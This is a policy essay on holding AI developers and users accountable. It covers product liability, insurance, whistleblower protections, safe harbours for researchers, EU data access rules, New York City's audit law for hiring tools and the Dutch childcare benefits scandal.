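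The Directive also limits two common ways of avoiding liability. A company cannot exclude its liability through its terms of service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can pursue its importer or authorised representative. A company like Clearview AI would therefore find it harder to avoid liability if it had either in Europe.

The right is narrow. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Mobley could not use it for a discriminatory rejection. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help developers of poorly understood models.

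Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A claimant should check that the national law is in force, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If a government is late, the claimant has to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive or seek compensation from the government. National laws can also differ. Article 18 lets states remove the defence that a defect was undiscoverable in some circumstances, and national law determines whether victims can recover losses such as pain and suffering.

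### What the presumption does to the incentive to withhold

Suppose an AI product causes $10 million of harm and the developer withholds its records. If the claimant has to prove a defect without them, the claimant has a 10% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $1 million. If the law presumes a defect when records are withheld, that chance rises to 60% and the expected payment to $6 million. The developer then gains by withholding only if the records would give the claimant a better than 60% chance of winning.

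| Claimant's chance of winning if the developer discloses | Expected payment after disclosure | Gain from withholding, no presumption | Gain from withholding, with presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | −$5.5 million |
| 30% | $3 million | $2 million | −$3 million |
| 80% | $8 million | $7 million | $2 million |

Without the presumption, the developer saves money by withholding any records that would give the claimant more than a 10% chance of winning. The presumption raises that threshold to 60%. It therefore works well against a developer with mildly embarrassing records, but one with terrible records still saves money by refusing. A separate fine of more than $2 million would remove that saving in the third row. Developers with better records now have a reason to disclose them, so judges can also treat refusal as a stronger sign of bad records than before,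 much as customers do in the unraveling argument.

The rule is weaker if the developer can hide that the records exist. If the court has a 50% chance of noticing, the expected payment after withholding is 0.5 × $6 million + 0.5 × $1 million, or $3.5 million. The developer then gains by hiding any records that would give the claimant more than a 35% chance of winning.

A developer must also consider other victims. Suppose 20 more people have suffered the same $10 million harm, and the records would raise each one's chance of winning from 10% to 80%. Disclosing the records in the first case would add $140 million to the developer's expected payments, so it would rather lose or settle that case than disclose them. The presumption cannot overcome this incentive unless the other claimants can use it too. The same incentive is a strong reason to let claimants share evidence and to restrict secret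 settlements.

The presumption also affects whether anyone sues. If a case costs $1.5 million to bring, a plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning would expect to recover less than that, while one with a 60% chance would expect to recover well over it.

### Insurance as private scrutiny

Insurance can make a company reveal information before anyone is hurt. Suppose a law forbids frontier AI development without liability cover. A developer would have to apply to an insurer, which would examine its records and safeguards, set a price and may demand improvements. The insurer would not need a court order to get this information, because a developer that withheld it would get no policy and could not legally continue frontier development.

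AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours this arrangement over licensed IVOs because the insurer risks its own capital on its judgement. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common in the United States, is a good historical precedent. It inspected the boilers it insured and used what it learned to improve its standards.

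Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from their claims. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and models change faster than claims arrive. An insurer may therefore charge such high premiums that careful developers cannot set themselves apart from careless ones, or copy a competitor's price without inspecting anything. Insurers could learn more from near misses, but only if developers report them and insurers share the results.

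Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. In 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley, sought approval from American regulators for policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. A compulsory insurance law could ban these exclusions from the required policy, but it could not easily force private insurers to sell that policy.

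Policy limits weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the largest losses. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but an insurer whose policy stops at $500 million expects to pay only $500,000. Its financial incentive is therefore a hundredth of society's. A law can require more cover, but beyond some amount no insurer could pay, and no payment would compensate for human extinction.

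The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators and arranges in advance how damages will be paid, offers a partial model. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that insurance, all of them contribute to a larger shared fund. Frontier developers could share a similar fund, which would give each of them a reason to watch the others. But Kierans and colleagues point out that limiting liability does not limit the harm, and victims or taxpayers bear whatever the fund cannot cover.

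The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If a certain kind of carelessness causes ten smaller accidents for every $50 billion catastrophe, a court would add $5 billion in punitive damages to each smaller case, so the developer would pay for the risk before the catastrophe happened. The idea is logical but difficult to apply, since nobody knows the ratio of smaller accidents to catastrophes. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

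Insurance creates a different conflict of interest once someone has been harmed. The insurer will have to pay if the claimant wins, so it has the same reason as the developer to resist discovery and settle quietly. Its inspection findings also stay private by default. A law could require insurers to report serious dangers to the regulator and to disclose whenever they cancel a developer's policy over safety.

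### Whether liability chills useful development

A developer pays for the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit it creates. If an AI system helps doctors save thousands of lives, most of the gain goes to the patients, while one wrong diagnosis could lead to a large claim. Heavy liability can therefore keep a product off the market even when it does more good than harm. It also hurts small firms most, because they cannot spread legal costs and premiums over billions in revenue.

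This happened in the 1980s, when lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market and threatened supplies. Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. They still received compensation, but the public learned less from lawsuits about how manufacturers had behaved.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the amount of liability matters more than its existence. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and only very high costs with less. Kierans and colleagues add that strict documentation rules have not stifled aviation software and may have helped it by making liability more predictable. They expect good records to reduce a responsible AI developer's legal costs and help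 it get insurance. That is probably true for a developer whose records show care, but a reckless developer's records would help prove claims against it, so it may prefer to write less down.

Some proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification. California's failed SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability, and Illinois's new frontier law excludes private suits under its own provisions. According to AI Frontiers, certification under a Connecticut pilot scheme will help a company in court but not protect it completely. The type of protection also affects access to evidence. A shield that ends a case at the start prevents discovery, while a limit on damages reduces the developer's financial risk but still lets the claimant ask for its records.

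## Protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers

A regulator or claimant may never ask for a document they don't know exists, but the employee who wrote it knows about it. Insiders can reveal what a company knew, when it knew it and whose warnings it ignored. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a letter from 20 House Democrats later described part of what the investigation had left out. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

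Outside researchers who test a product without an invitation can't see the company's internal warnings, but they choose their own questions and test the version customers use, which may differ from the one the company gives its auditors. Around the start of 2024, the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that short prompts could make the image generator Midjourney produce near-copies of film stills. This was good evidence about Midjourney's training data, which the company had not disclosed.

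### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

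The company may never have needed to enforce the agreements. They also barred former employees from mentioning that the agreements existed, so outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction with the company.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details of what had alarmed them. The criticism was fair, although confidentiality agreements restrict exactly those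 details. Most whistleblower laws would not have helped, because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and most of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve any.

### What the new laws protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting this to the right people, or make them sign a contract that prevents such reports.

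Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government, and SB 53 created new violations to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, cites as examples a misleading statement about a company's framework and a failure to report an incident. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices a dangerous but legal practice has no clear protection for reporting it.

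An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

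A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, such as reinstating the employee. It must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses.

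The Illinois law copies most of this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and adds access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. However, it creates no right for individuals to sue, so an employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has also covered dangers to public health or safety.

The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favour of it. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it as in committee in July 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless Congress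 passes it before 3 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | Pending |
| Who can report? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | As in California | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What can they report? | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the Act | As in California | Violations of federal law involving AI; a substantial and specific danger that the company failed to respond to appropriately |
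| Who can receive a protected report? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Includes the attorney general's hotline and an internal channel | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company who can act |
| What follows retaliation? | A lawsuit for damages, fees and court orders | No private lawsuit under this Act | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |

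### Gaps in the protection

LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would fall below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and that nobody can estimate a new technology's harm that precisely. An employee who guesses wrong may lose protection. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also omit contractors, whom developers often hire to look for weaknesses in a model by attacking it. An amendment removed them from the bill's protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The federal bill would cover a developer's own contractors but not researchers whose employer has an agreement to test the developer's models. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend covering anyone who receives access to a non-public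 system under a written agreement. They also recommend removing the phrase about failing to respond "appropriately", because a company could cite almost any response to argue that the employee was not protected.

California can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, half a percent of what Kokotajlo risked. A successful lawsuit costs the company more but may not cover the employee's losses. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year loses a year's pay and $2 million in unvested shares. Double back pay under the federal bill would come to $800,000, a third of the $2.4 million loss. The bill also provides for compensation, but Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled whether this includes unvested shares. They propose naming equity in the law, protecting employees' immigration status and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

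Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. SB 53 also lets companies try to identify an anonymous reporter, which would be easy if only a dozen people knew about the problem.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

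In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that staff could no longer tell what might get them fired. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

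OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of the violations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

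The public evidence cannot settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may also have good reasons not to describe the information it was trying to protect. If one of the researchers sued under SB 53, the court would ask these questions:

1. **Was the researcher a covered employee?** Probably, since all three worked on safety and two had investigated a major incident.
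2. **What did the researcher report?** Sharing research ideas would not qualify. The researcher would need to have reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, with reasonable cause to believe it.
3. **Who received the report?** This is the most difficult question for the researchers. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so neither is on the list of protected recipients. A warning to an OpenAI manager could qualify.
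4. **Did a protected report contribute to the dismissal?** The researcher would have to show that it probably did. The open letter cannot count, because they wrote it after OpenAI had fired them.
5. **Would OpenAI have fired the researcher anyway?** OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence. The court could examine the written policy, ask whether the company had enforced it before and compare how it treated other employees who talked to METR.

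The federal bill would not solve the third problem, because it does not list private evaluators as recipients either. The omission will matter more when Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. Auditors need the developer's employees to be able to tell them when a summary is misleading or important records are missing. Legislatures should protect disclosures to authorised auditors, at least for information within the scope of the audit.

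In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They gave the company until 13 November to answer, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information.

### Terms of service and research safe harbours

A company can't fire outside researchers, but they usually need an account with it to do their work. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, collect outputs automatically or generate harmful material. A safety researcher may have to do all of these to find out whether a safeguard works. Midjourney banned Southen's account while he was investigating the near-copies it produced, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue.

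Legal risk is harder to judge. A company might claim that a researcher broke a contract, accessed a computer without authorisation or bypassed a technical protection on copyrighted work. Even if it never sues, a letter from its lawyers will probably lead a doctoral student to choose another topic.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, since a company could otherwise keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by cutting off access.

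They also wanted to stop companies from deciding alone who counts as a good-faith researcher, because a company could use that power to exclude its critics. Universities or other independent bodies could review applications for access. If a company suspended a researcher, it would have to give reasons and allow an appeal.

The US government has done little to protect outside researchers. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into AI bias and other harmful outputs from the law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It concluded that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

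Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the more detailed versions. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their findings. The evaluators must not misuse user data, deliberately endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A company generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would materially increase a systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The promise covers only evaluators who receive this access, so someone testing with an ordinary account still depends on the terms of service for protection.

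HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Businesses that adopt it authorise good-faith testing and agree not to sue over it.

Several developers also run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find ways around their safeguards. These programmes uncover real problems, but often impose conditions on participants. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could make GPT-5 answer ten dangerous questions about biology with a single prompt. The company chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Secrecy was reasonable for that subject, but a researcher who wants to warn the public needs terms that allow disclosure.

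### Data access under the Digital Services Act

A safe harbour lets researchers test what they can already access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them a right to some of a company's data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers can ask for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, but they can work for a nonprofit rather than a university. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or children.

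Researchers who want non-public data must apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, explain why they need the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. This route opened in October 2025, after the Commission adopted the detailed rules.

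Unlike most voluntary programmes, the procedure does not let a platform reject a project simply because it dislikes the research question. But Article 40 does not cover AI developers as such. Researchers can use it to study what the chatbot Grok posts on X, because X is a designated platform, but not to request records from a chatbot that isn't part of any designated service.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate database of advertisements. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, accusing the Commission of investigating superficially and violating X's right to defend itself. Researchers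 who needed the data when the duty to provide access took effect in 2023 waited more than two years for the decision.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

X has also used its terms of service against a critic in court. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, reported that X had failed to act on hate speech. In July 2023 X sued the group, alleging that it had collected posts in breach of the terms and improperly obtained data from a monitoring service. X said the reports had driven advertisers away and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

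Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He noted that X wanted compensation for the reports' effects without having to show that they were false, as a defamation claim would require. California's law against lawsuits that target public participation helped the nonprofit, because it lets a judge reject weak claims early and can make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs. X appealed. In December 2025 the US government barred the nonprofit's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of promoting censorship.

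OpenAI's dispute with its critics is less clear. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer. Calvin said it demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was then supporting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had joined the campaign against its restructuring, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

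A company that suspects an opponent of organising its critics can reasonably ask who pays them. The questions about SB 53 are harder to justify, because Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not a bill on AI safety. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by speaking up.

Anyone who receives an excessive subpoena can ask a judge to narrow or cancel it, but this takes a lawyer, and a group with only a few employees may have to stop its other work to respond. A court could make the process fairer by requiring a company to explain in advance why it needs an advocacy group's private communications, and to pay for collecting them.

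### The case for limits

A developer has good reasons not to let every employee or researcher decide what to disclose. Publishing a way to make a chatbot explain how to produce a pathogen may help more attackers than defenders. A dismissed employee can exaggerate a concern, and a competitor can pose as a researcher to copy a model. Free Press Journal reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest does not prove the accusation, but companies have to take that kind of threat seriously.

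Research access has also harmed users. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz created by an academic. Conversations with a chatbot can be much more revealing than a Facebook profile, and removing names may not hide who wrote them.

But companies can use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising with the help of volunteers. The company cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

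Most of these dangers justify controlling where sensitive details go rather than punishing people for raising concerns. A whistleblower can tell the attorney general that a safeguard failed without sending the dangerous output, and a researcher can give the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing. Protections for either group should not cover someone who sells secrets, steals model weights or keeps users' private data without needing it.

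### A channel people would use

A reporting channel can satisfy the law and still receive no reports. Anyone designing one should check the following:

- **Coverage.** Contractors, former employees and outside evaluators can use it, as well as permanent staff.
- **A standard people can meet.** A reasonable belief that something is dangerous is enough. Nobody has to predict the number of deaths.
- **An outside recipient.** At least one recipient does not work for the company, understands frontier models and has the power to investigate.
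- **Confidentiality.** The recipient protects the reporter's identity, and the company may not try to discover it.
- **Deadlines.** The reporter receives an acknowledgement within days and regular updates after that. If nothing happens, the rules say who can hear the concern next, and when the reporter may go public.
- **Clear rules on sharing.** Employees who work with outside evaluators know in writing what they may discuss, on which devices and with whose approval.
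- **Realistic compensation.** It includes lost shares, and a court can restore someone's job or access before the case ends. Employees on work visas have help to stay in the country.
- **Protection for accounts.** An outside researcher who follows the rules faces neither a ban nor a lawsuit, and someone independent decides disputes over good faith.
- **A secure route for hazardous details.** The reporter can describe the problem without sending dangerous material by ordinary email, and any delay in publication has a time limit.
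- **Published results.** The company or regulator publishes how many reports it received and how many led to a change. If a company with thousands of employees receives none for a year, someone independent should ask the staff why.

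## Holding governments and companies that use AI to account

Employers and benefits offices that buy software to screen applicants or score claims may know little about how it works. But they decide whom to reject or investigate, and outsiders can often hold them to account more easily than they can the developer. For example, the Dutch regulator could threaten Clearview AI's users with fines, even though it could do little against the company itself.

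### How users avoid responsibility

A government or company that uses AI can blame the vendor, and the vendor can reply that its customers make the decisions, as Workday does in *Mobley v. Workday*. A person affected by a decision may then find nobody who accepts responsibility for it.

In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled that a supplier's secrecy does not excuse a British public body from its legal duty to consider how its policies affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had scanned crowds with facial recognition without checking whether the software made more mistakes with some groups, and the manufacturer would not reveal the details needed to test it. The court found the manufacturer's secrecy understandable but held that the force could not delegate its duty. On that reasoning, a public body that cannot get evidence from its supplier must test the product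 another way or stop using it.

A user can also claim that a person made the decision and the software only advised. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a prison sentence from a judge who had seen a risk score calculated by a secret formula. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it.

Outsiders with the right records can test a claim that officials review an AI system's recommendations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) suggests tracking how often officials reject the recommendations and how quickly they approve them. An official who approves 200 in an hour averages 18 seconds on each. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence of poor review, because an accurate system rarely needs correcting. An auditor could also add a few cases with deliberate mistakes and see whether officials notice them.

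Public bodies have a further defence that few private users share, an exemption for security or policing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

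The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, just high enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

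Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had helped shape this definition.

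For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the other 373 employers that published no audit may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

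The published results were suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had reason not to publish. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes companies' fear that lawyers would use the figures against them. The unraveling argument fails here too, because many of the employers that published nothing may have had nothing to publish.

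Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city kept no central collection, and some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

Many audits also lacked demographic data. Suppose another 40 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 140, or 29%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule in this way.

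The law allows fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but leaves unclear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depends on complaints to enforce it, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.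 The department had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Local Law 144's central mistake is letting employers decide privately that they are exempt, and better enforcement will not fix that. A better law would make employers declare every automated tool they use in hiring, including those they consider exempt, and give a reason for each exemption. Officials could then check a sample of the exemptions. Small employers could fairly object to the paperwork, so vendors could file the technical details of each tool once for all their customers. Vendors usually hold the model and its training data, but the current law places no duties on them.

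### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. Between about 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It made many of them repay their whole allowance, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

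From 2013, an algorithm scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International later found that they received no explanation of those scores.

An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed much of the harm. The algorithm helped decide whom to investigate, but officials demanded full repayment because of a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. Officials also targeted whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency.

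The authority often did not tell parents what they had done wrong. Some finally received their files in 2019, but officials had blacked out much of the text. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had warned in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but parliament did not receive her memo until October 2020. Ministers had also kept internal documents from parliament, arguing that officials needed to discuss policy in private.

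It took several people and institutions to uncover what had happened. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that the authority had stopped the benefits of many families who used the same agency in Eindhoven. The national ombudsman investigated and recommended compensation in 2017, but could not order it. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept publishing documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself.

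The junior finance minister resigned over the scandal in December 2019 and the whole government in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the election that March. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, though many waited years for a full settlement. It also agreed to stop withholding documents from parliament on the grounds that they revealed officials' private policy discussions. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

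The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A fine deters a public body much less than a company, because it mostly moves taxpayers' money from one part of the state to another. A regulator can do more by ordering an agency to stop using a system, reopen old decisions and name the official responsible for correcting them.

### What the public-sector tools can compel

| Tool | What it can compel | Main limit |
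|---|---|---|
| Public register | A list of systems and their purposes, if registration is compulsory | Agencies may leave systems out |
| Impact assessment | A written analysis of the risks, usually before use | The agency usually writes it and can proceed anyway |
| Inspector general or national auditor | Internal records and answers from officials | Most can only recommend changes |
| Freedom of information request | Existing records | Exemptions for secrets, security and internal advice |
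| Procurement terms | Whatever the supplier agreed to, such as logs, tests and audits | Usually only the agency can enforce them |
| Court review | Reasons, evidence and an end to unlawful use | Somebody affected has to sue |

Registers of AI use help outsiders decide what to ask about. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. But a register is unreliable if nobody checks it. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city responded to a critical state audit by saying that its latest list contained a record number of tools, which does not show that the list is complete. An auditor could look for missing tools by comparing the register with agencies' software invoices.

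Impact assessments are most useful when a law specifies which results prohibit a system's use. Otherwise, an agency can describe a serious risk accurately and still accept it on behalf of people who have no say in the decision.

National auditors can find problems before anyone sues. In 2022 the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. In the United States, each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can demand documents from the agency and its contractors. These officials need protection from the governments they investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later called the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

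Journalists and campaigners can use freedom of information laws without proving that a system harmed them. However, these laws generally cover only existing documents, so an agency that never tested its software has no test results to release. Requesters should ask for contracts, emails and invoices as well as test reports, and if the agency did no tests, they should treat that as a finding.

An agency has the most power over a supplier before it signs a contract, so that is when it should secure the right to test the system, keep its logs, show both to auditors and courts, and take its data to another supplier. California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) told officials to recommend certifications in which companies that want state contracts would explain their safeguards against bias, illegal content and violations of civil liberties. The state can hold a supplier to what it certifies,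 but has only the supplier's word for it unless the contract lets someone verify it.

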